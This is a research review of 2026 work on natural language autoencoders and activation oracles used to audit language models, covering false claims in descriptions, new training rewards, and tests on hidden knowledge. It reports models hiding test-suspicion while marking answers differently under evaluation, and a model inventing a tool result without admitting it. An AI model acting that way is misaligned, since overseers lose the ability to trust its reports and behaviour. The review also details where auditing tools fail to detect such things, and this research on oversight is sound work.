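Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the mistakes that a reader can check against the text. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims about that text. Haiku then judged whether the text supported each claim and how specific the claim was. Haiku sometimes misclassified claims, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single claim.

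Across all the texts, claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, some claims gave the theme, such as records of the Joseon dynasty. Others named an entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, or gave a detail, such as a supposed quotation. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which fit the subject of the Korean text but did not appear in it.

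This pattern probably occurs because many words in a text indicate its theme, while a name may occur only once. The activation at one position therefore probably encodes the theme but may not preserve the name. The verbalizer writes specific details anyway because the summaries in its warm start contained many of them.

Claims that recur at several positions are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had already appeared at the earlier positions. If, for example, a true claim reappears in a neighbouring description half of the time and a false one a tenth of the time, each reappearance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by five. This calculation assumes independent errors, but the errors aren't independent, because the same verbalizer reads similar activations and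 can repeat the same error. Themes probably also recur more than details do, so recurrence may partly be another measure of how general a claim is.

The reconstructor can be used to test individual claims, because deleting a claim that doesn't match the activation should do little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction error rose more for true claims than for false ones. Among the false claims, it rose more for those related to the text than for unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so the change in error is only weak evidence about any single claim.

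The rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training, even though true claims help reconstruction more. These measurements cover only claims about the input text. A claim that the model suspects a test cannot be checked against the text, and the verbalizer may get such claims wrong at a different rate.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld objected in October 2026 that a description only has to identify an activation to reconstruct it. An experiment from earlier research helps illustrate this objection. Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin", and when researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

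Two possible descriptions of that activation, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", both refer to Texas. If the reconstructor recovers only Texas from each, they get the same score, although only the first gives any information about how the model got from the question to the answer. A description can therefore be sufficient to identify an activation without being faithful to what the activation does.

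Šekrst and Geld see the same pattern in the deletion test. They argue that if the reconstruction score measured truth, related and unrelated false claims would lower a description's score equally. Instead, the reconstructor seems to respond to how close a claim is to the text's subject. This seems right, although closeness and truth are hard to separate here. The claim that the text cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is false, but it correctly implies that the text is about Korean history, so deleting it removes that information too.

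The experiment with false summaries in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* had already shown that reconstruction can be good even when the text is mostly false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise found that models can pass the reconstruction test by conveying only the gist or by using a private code.

None of this means that the descriptions are usually wrong about the model's processing, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't rely on reconstruction to confirm their findings. Their independent checks support some claims better than others:

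- **Replies in Russian.** The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to predict a specific fault in the training data, which they then found.
- **The rigged tool.** The descriptions suggested that the model had reused its own answer of 491, and the attribution graph confirmed this.
- **Suspicion of a test.** The comparisons showed that something in the activations differs between evaluations and ordinary use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

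Some descriptions contained correct claims about what the model was doing, but this evidence comes from a few case studies, which can't show how often such claims are wrong in general.

More worryingly, Šekrst and Geld argue that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use NLAs. Unlike model organisms, ordinary models don't come with a known answer about hidden objectives or deception. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since the test they propose, editing a claim and steering with the difference, works on any activation. However, several descriptions might predict the same change in behaviour.

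Šekrst and Geld also propose that NLAs separate claims that identify an activation from claims about its role, and label the claims about its role as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They would show users the error rate on the claims that can be checked, and assume that the rate on the other claims is at least as high.

Denamganaï, who proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that words keep their ordinary meaning, tested in the same month how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. Descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations were good enough to tell which conversation an account came from. They were much less useful for telling a true account of a conversation from one with a claim or two altered, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". On this task, a language model did only a little better with the right descriptions than with unrelated ones, but it almost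 always chose correctly when it read the conversation itself.

The words in the descriptions appear to keep enough of their ordinary meaning to convey the subject, but the details a reader needs are missing or wrong. Private conventions between the verbalizer and the reconstructor did not explain this failure.

### When better reconstruction brings more false claims

The false-claim rate may not stay flat in other models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard NLA training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. It counted a claim as unsupported if the text contradicted it or gave no basis for it, and excluded predictions and claims about the hidden computation of the model being described.

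An index combining unsupported claims with writing faults rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. By the end, 78 to 84 percent of the checked claims were unsupported. For the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released, the share ranged from 76 to 93 percent. In one source text, the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell, and his last name as Scott Gellell.

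These results don't directly contradict the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for Claude, because the models and judges were different. But they suggest that a flat rate can't be counted on.

The descriptions also became more informative during the same training. Lek and colleagues paired similar sources that imply different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a language model who lent the book, giving it the description of either the correct source or the other one. The correct answer's log-probability was higher with the correct source's description, and this gap grew from about 0.6–1.1 at the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps. Most of the increase came from the other source's description making the correct answer less likely, which also requires that description to be specific to its own source.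 Descriptions can therefore convey more about a text while containing more false claims.

### What squared error leaves out

Lek and colleagues also found that the standard reward ignores some kinds of information even when the reconstructor is perfect. Suppose for simplicity that an activation is a single number, and that two descriptions leave different possibilities open:

| Description | Possible activations | Mean | Expected squared error of the best guess |
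| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 or 1, each with chance 1/2 | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| B | 0 with chance 3/4, −2 or 2 with chance 1/8 each | 0 | ¾ × 0 + ⅛ × 4 + ⅛ × 4 = 1 |

The best guess under squared error is the mean, so the reconstructor should guess 0 whether the description is A or B, and the expected error is 1 in both cases. If A and B apply equally often, a vaguer description that covers both leads to the same guess and the same expected error. The verbalizer therefore can't reduce the expected error by specifying which of the two applies, even though A rules out 0.

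A reward based on probability would be higher for the correct description than for the vague one. Under the vague description, an activation of 1 has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, and description A raises this to ½. Description B raises the probability of an activation of 0 from 3/8 to 3/4. The correct description always doubles the probability of the true activation, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the log probability.

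The same problem arises with real activations, which NLA training rescales to length 1. If μ is the mean of the activations that fit a description, the best possible reconstruction has an expected squared error of

2 − 2‖μ‖

Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely directions: right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the mean of right and left is zero, so the error is 2, the same as without the description.

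### Flow-NLA

Their method, **Flow-NLA**, replaces the reconstructor with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. It gets the description together with a noisy version of the activation,

noisy activation = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise. It then estimates the noise, which amounts to estimating the original activation. In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation is (1, 0), pointing right, and the noisy version, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). This is about as close to "up" as to "right". Without a description, the best estimate at the noise level in Lek and colleagues' example is about (0.48, 0.41), a compromise between the two. If the description says "horizontal", "up" is no longer possible, and the estimate moves to about (0.91, 0). The squared error falls from about 0.44 to 0.01.

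The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ (average squared error in estimating ε) dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²)

λ runs from −8, where the input is almost all noise, to 8, where it is almost all activation. Most of the useful signal comes from the levels in between. Near 8, the model can recover the activation regardless of the description, and near −8, the best estimate again depends only on the mean.

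This reward is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description, apart from a constant that is the same for every description of that activation. The constant doesn't affect training, which only compares descriptions of the same activation. In the four-direction example, a correct "horizontal" raises the reward by about log 2 on average. The rest of the recipe, including the warm start and the KL penalty, is much the same as for a standard NLA.

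| Target model | Training | Unsupported claims | Writing faults per description | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

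The last column shows how often a language model could infer properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone. Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer false claims for all three models, with little loss on this measure. On a test of predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA scored 2 points lower for Qwen and 4 points lower for Apertus, but 2 points higher for Gemma.

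Even so, well over half of the claims remain unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase in false claims that standard training causes, and does less to reduce those already present after the warm start. It is also unclear why it helps with false claims. The squared-error argument explains why the new reward captures more information, but a false statement that helps predict the activation can still earn a reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

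### Rebuilding the text and answering from it

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, took a different approach called **AVPO**. When an activation oracle gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it failed to read the information or failed to use it. AVPO separates these steps:

1. An inverter receives the activation at the last token of a short text and tries to write out the text. It doesn't receive any question.
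2. A separate language model, which AVPO doesn't train, answers questions from the reconstructed text alone.

A user can therefore read the intermediate text and find out where an answer came from. The inverter first learns from pairs of activations and texts, with every token counting equally. This gives it no reason to care more about the host of an awards ceremony than about the word "the". Zhao and colleagues therefore have it write eight reconstructions of each text and score them:

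score = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × details + 0.30 × names and numbers

The first two terms measure how well the question-answering model answers one question about the main idea and one about a detail. The third measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers, which falls if the reconstruction leaves some out or adds wrong ones. Training then makes high-scoring reconstructions more probable relative to low-scoring ones. Training on the better reconstructions alone hardly helped.

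They tested this on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the inverter. UAV is an earlier verbalizer from the same group.

| Method | Gist | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| UAV | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.346 | 0.433 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.625 | 0.623 |

The improvement is large, but Qwen3-32B both provided the training rewards and scored this test, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. The reconstructions also became more repetitive: the share in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5 percent before preference training to 37 percent after it.

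A test on new material used one-sentence summaries of patient notes, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the cases where a simple rule wasn't enough. The inverter in this test was based on Llama itself. The earlier verbalizers made up a patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, while AVPO did so in 10 percent. But AVPO gave the correct name only 3 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 9 percent for the others, so it mostly avoided errors by not giving a name.

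The inverter's low rate of invented names is probably due to the question-answering model, which can decline to answer when the reconstruction contains no name, whereas the other verbalizers nearly always answer. Preference training doesn't explain it, because the rate was even lower before that training, at 6 percent. Preference training also made some facts harder to recover. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 percent, no better than answering without any text.

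AVPO has a more basic limitation for auditing. It aims to return the text that the target model read, which an auditor normally has already. A perfect inverter would add nothing to what Li and colleagues' text-only baseline gets. For the question about Dallas, an inverter that wrote "Texas" would lose points for adding a name that isn't in the question, even though the model represents Texas while working out the answer, "Austin". The method is useful for measuring how much of a text an activation preserves, but its training discourages the inverter from reporting unspoken steps and hidden knowledge, which are what privileged information would consist of.

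### Rewarding true claims directly

Bazzani and Mossing, in November 2026, kept the NLA's reconstruction reward and added a second one for factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text up to the activation's position, along with four continuations of it, and gives each description a score s from 1 to 9. The reward becomes

reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

Setting β to 0.0213 made the new term account for about half of the variation in the reward. Specific, correct claims raise the score, while invented details lower it sharply. Claims that Opus can't check, such as those about the model's inner state, don't affect it.

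They first used the factuality reward throughout training. False claims became rarer, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The standard NLA's description placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the description from the NLA trained with the factuality reward mentioned only a "likely university setting".

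This result is consistent with scoring rules that gave almost no credit for vague statements, because leaving out a detail can still score better on average than guessing it. Suppose that a correct university scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and the verbalizer's best guess is right 40 percent of the time. Naming the university then has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, whereas "a university" scores about zero. If the activation doesn't contain the name, more training can't raise the 40 percent by much, but it can teach the verbalizer to write "a university" instead of guessing.

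Bazzani and Mossing therefore applied the reward only for 50 further steps after the usual 500. This substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims, and a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Most other test results didn't get meaningfully worse, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts they had planted in the activations. This may be a side effect of rewarding agreement with the text, since a planted concept is in the activation but not in the text. Lek and colleagues had decided against using the source text as supervision for a similar reason. They expected it to bias descriptions away from information that only the activation contains.

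## Tests on hidden knowledge and on the causes of behaviour, August to November 2026

The factuality reward compares descriptions with the input text, so it can't show whether a description explains what the model did. Testing an explanation requires behaviour with a known cause, and in a model organism researchers know only the causes they planted. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a way to get experimental evidence about the causes of ordinary behaviour, such as Gemma's misreading of the randomNum function.

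### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Their pipeline is called **CHIVE**, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
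4. A judge decides how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

The randomNum function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first two operations give 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these operations correctly and then gave the range as 2 to 9 anyway. The agent tried edits such as these:

| Edit | Wrong range | Change in points |
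| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | – |
| Rename "max" and "min" as "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 |
| Rename only "min", as "offset" | 7% | −80 |
| Rename only "max", as "a" | 17% | −70 |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | −44 |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 |
| Add a comment explaining both parameters | 73% | −14 |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | +6 |

So the error depends mostly on having two names that together suggest a range, and even an explicit comment hardly helps.

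Karvonen and colleagues turn such edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Here, the first three renamings would give true claims, and the comment and the missing code would give false ones. The edit with "upper" and "lower" falls between the two thresholds, so it would be left out. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had chosen to try each of those edits.

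### Tools that added nothing to the transcript

A **predictor agent** then read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would mean running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

The score is the AUC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the scores were:

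| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

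The predictors did use what the tools returned. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". As a result, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In one misleading case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. Xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers. With these descriptions, the predictor lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

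The descriptions in this case covered the subject but not the reason for the choice, which was typical. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge examine the NLA outputs for 479 true claims. The outputs almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three claims (0.6 percent). Checking every token, instead of only those the predictor had picked, raised this to 1.2 percent. Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUC by 0.001.

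An NLA describes one activation at a time, so it is not surprising that its descriptions rarely include causes. A causal claim such as "The default value is why the model wrote xqc" is about how two positions are connected and what would happen if one of them changed. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations contain such relations. Recovering them may require access to the model's weights or circuits, or the current tools may miss them.

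### Why the same tools work on model organisms

These tools had helped in tests on model organisms, including the auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause lies. Narrow fine-tuning adds to the activations a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. If "moon" keeps coming up in a conversation about cooking, it is probably the secret word. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually a feature of the prompt, like the default value "xqc", so it doesn't stand out from the rest of the prompt's content.

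The tools might still be useful for suggesting causes that no one has thought of. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours from the NLA case studies on Opus 4.6 to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for its five best explanations. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. Opus 4.1 suggested the faulty translations behind the foreign-language replies every time. This weakens the case that the NLA was needed to come up with these explanations, although a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right.

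The negative result covers only behaviour that a simple edit can explain, where one could run the edit instead of using the tools. Some effects may be impossible to predict by any means, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The tools may do better on questions that no edit can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion affected a reply, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

Training the target model, Qwen3-8B, to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour brought it close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. Qwen had evidently learned how it tends to behave, but there was no sign that it was drawing on privileged information.

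### Knowledge that a model has but does not report

In November, Bazzani and Mossing asked whether an NLA could at least reveal facts that a model represents but can't or won't state. The facts were the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a passage of prose was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Representing these facts helps a model predict the next word, but its training as an assistant probably includes little practice in stating them. They removed texts that gave the answer away.

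They then asked Qwen3-8B each question in 32 wordings. In one condition it received the text, and in the other it received only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost every wording.

The descriptions can't contain more information about the author than the text does, but they can make that information easier to use. If the activations for an old novel encode its period, and a description mentions eighteenth-century prose, Qwen only has to repeat that instead of inferring the period from the style.

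The verbalizer may instead have learned to draw conclusions that Qwen doesn't draw, because the NLA's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. Qwen also received eight descriptions of each position, which gave it several chances to find a clue. Training a copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary from the text alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

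The advantage also depends on Qwen being a weak reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, which leaves little for descriptions to add. Qwen's answers lack the knowledge, but a better reader with only the text can supply much of it, so it isn't privileged information in the strict sense. This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with CHIVE, where strong models read the transcripts of weaker ones. Descriptions might be more useful for auditing the strongest available model, since there is no better reader to use instead, but testing this would require new facts that the model represents and can't report.

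### Whether a hint mattered, and whether an answer was invented

Two further tests are closer to an audit. In the first, Qwen reads 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen got the last question wrong. The square had misled Qwen in cases where Qwen answered correctly without it, and had made no difference where Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then read a description of the activation at the last square and had to decide which kind of case it came from. There were 438 cases of each kind.

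The question in this test, unlike in the earlier hint test, is what Qwen would have done without the hint, as in CHIVE. Scores rose during the first 100 steps of NLA training and then levelled off, and no change to the NLA's design raised them. Like the CHIVE result, this suggests that better descriptions don't automatically contain more about causes.

In the second test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and invented the result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented part contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen's activations encoded that the records weren't real. The judge wrongly reported an invented result in only about 1 percent of transcripts without one. But scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

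### More layers and more positions

For six models with a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA named the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. They therefore trained a version that receives activations from layers 8 through 35 but still reconstructs only those of layer 24. The new version was better than the original at finding these secret words and at naming concepts planted at layer 12, and did about as well or better on the other tests.

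A further version also receives a summary of the earlier positions, in the form of a weighted average of their layer-24 activations:

z = w₁Vh₁ + w₂Vh₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1

V is a learned matrix, and the weights are larger for positions that the network has learned to treat as relevant to the current one. This change improved the dating of prose but made little difference elsewhere. The researchers combined both changes with a short period of factuality training, and the resulting NLA beat the standard one on most of their tests, with exceptions including the misleading hint and the author's age.

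They also tried to read long transcripts with fewer descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. With stretches of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 625 descriptions instead of 10,000. Averaging shrinks a concept present at only one of the 16 positions to a sixteenth of its strength, but a concept present at all 16 keeps its full strength while unrelated content partly cancels out. Averaging therefore made secret words harder to find, because they show up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. It made invented passages easier to detect, until the stretch became longer than the passage. Training on averages as well as single activations reduced the drop in performance on secret words.

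### Why longer training can lower a score

The falling scores for dating prose and naming maths methods are one case in which descriptions lack useful information. Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations for such gaps, and each fits different tests:

- **The activation doesn't contain it.** This may be true of the misleading hint and the author's age, where neither longer training nor a new design helped. Opus 4.8 also found age harder to infer from text than period or native language.
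- **The activation contains it, but the reward doesn't favour it.** This fits the method and the period, which appeared in early descriptions and later became rarer.
- **The reward favours it, but the NLA hasn't learned to report it yet.** Scores for secret words and planted concepts kept rising for most of training, so more training might still help.

### Unspoken steps in arithmetic

Bazzani and Mossing's maths test accepts any plausible method, which a verbalizer could guess from the problem and the answer. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, had tried something stricter in June. They gave open models about 900 competition problems and had them answer at once, so that any reasoning had to happen inside the network. An NLA then described the activation just before the answer, and graders looked for the answer and for the steps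 leading to it. On the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45, the results in percent were:

| In the description | Gemma-3-27B, right | Gemma-3-27B, wrong | Llama-3.3-70B, right | Llama-3.3-70B, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answer | 84 | 47 | 78 | 38 |
| The model's answer, singled out from others | 42 | 0 | 44 | 10 |
| Some hint of reasoning | 76 | 14 | 60 | 21 |
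| Reasonably coherent reasoning | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

One of the best descriptions, much more orderly than most, came from a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some wrong numbers.

Even the good descriptions might have been made up after the fact. Sensible steps are easier to invent for a right answer than for a wrong one, so this would produce the same pattern as in the table. Hu and Greenblatt also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem alone, and the best of ten let the reconstructor recover the activation as well as the real description did. When they varied only the price in a problem about cans of soup, the average activation across all the variants was a better estimate of each activation than the NLA's reconstruction, in all three models tested.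 These NLAs are too imprecise to rely on for details that depend on a problem's numbers.

Oracles have a similar problem. An oracle for Qwen3-8B, given activations from a problem's text, wrote convincing solutions just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong as when it hadn't. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle made up answers to arithmetic problems, and that its predictions of which of two options a model was about to choose had an AUC of only 0.55.

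Hu and Greenblatt's most useful control tested whether steering corrects an answer because of the specific edit made to the description. One problem asks for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers removed this mention and steered Gemma with the difference between the two descriptions, it answered 6. But across 65 such problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with the edit from a random other problem corrected 10, so the corrected answer is only weak evidence that the description had identified the cause of the error.

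In the steering check that Šekrst and Geld propose, a change in the expected direction is weak evidence unless unrelated edits fail to produce it.

### Subtracting the original model

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, from October, has an NLA describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, as Karvonen and colleagues had done with an oracle. Taking the difference removes what the two models share, which makes sense if the tools work best on content that fine-tuning has added.

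An NLA learns only from ordinary activations, so it wasn't obvious that it could describe a difference. The researchers first tried word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", where the expected word is "queen". In four models, the descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. When the third word alone never brought up the answer, the descriptions still named it 77 to 82 percent of the time.

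An NLA can also be reused on a lightly fine-tuned model, usually with little loss. Reconstruction was noticeably worse for Llama-3.3-70B, where fine-tuning had moved the activations furthest. Reconstruction failed for Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen with extensive further training on code.

The main test used 20 secret-word versions of each model and everyday requests unrelated to the words. Descriptions of the difference named the secret word for most versions. The best positions were before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor wouldn't need to find a revealing question or have the model write anything. But "book" and "song" came up for nearly every model, so a word is weak evidence until an auditor has checked for it in the other models' descriptions.

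The assistant's turn was the least informative part of the prompt, whereas Bazzani and Mossing found secret words most often at the start of that turn. The two studies used different models and read different vectors, but the prompts may matter too. Representing a secret word just before replying would help a model answer a question about that word, but wouldn't help it write a bedtime story.

The method did less well at identifying harmful training. Three versions of Qwen had learned from the same kinds of harmful advice as in the oracle tests, on finance, medicine and extreme sports. An agent used each tool's output to work out what the training had been about, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5:

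| Source of evidence | Average grade |
| --- | --- |
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Questions to both models, no internals | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines a Patchscope, the logit lens and steering, and needs no training. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned finance only in passing, so the agent tended to miss that topic.

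Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the rate at which Qwen's descriptions named unfamiliar secret words from 9.2 to 35.8 percent. The rate for other models' words mostly stayed below 2 percent, so the NLA hadn't just learned to list nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate of naming the right word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

### Suspicion of a test, one prompt at a time

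Unlike a secret word, a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change from one conversation to the next. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November, provides a label for each prompt that shows whether the model suspects a test. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the sign "§" in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught Qwen to use the sign but to stop writing about evaluation in its reasoning.

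When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, Qwen used the sign on 99.7 percent of questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU and 14.8 percent of real user prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0 percent and rose to 94.3 percent when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Stating that it was *not* an evaluation brought the rate below 1 percent on every dataset reported.

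The sign is an imperfect label, but it gives the tools something definite to predict. It follows cues that a prompt is a test question, but not the suspicion about a user's intentions that the original Qwen often voiced on harmful requests. Its response to the system prompt could also come from a simpler association between the sign and being told about an evaluation.

The researchers built all the tools on the original Qwen, so none of them could have learned what the sign meant. The tools read activations from before the sign appeared. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each, just before the model began to reason:

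| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real user conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Prompts with evaluation triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these figures make the tools look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. On the reasoning problems, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Some of the failures may have occurred because the model didn't suspect a test until later, while reasoning, but reading later activations didn't reliably help.

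The tools do badly on this model organism, which seems to contradict their success with secret words. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation can account for both results. Here fine-tuning added a habit that depends on the prompt, so there is no constant foreign concept to look for, and the cues that trigger the habit are plainly visible.

The results are also compatible with the earlier comparisons on Opus 4.6, in which NLA descriptions mentioned tests more often where more suspicion would be expected. Suppose that descriptions mention a test in 30 percent of the transcripts where a model suspects one and in 10 percent of the others. The difference would be unmistakable over a thousand transcripts of each kind, but the AUC for telling individual transcripts apart would be only 0.6. If the descriptions of a transcript did not mention a test, the odds that the model suspected one would fall by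 only 22 percent.
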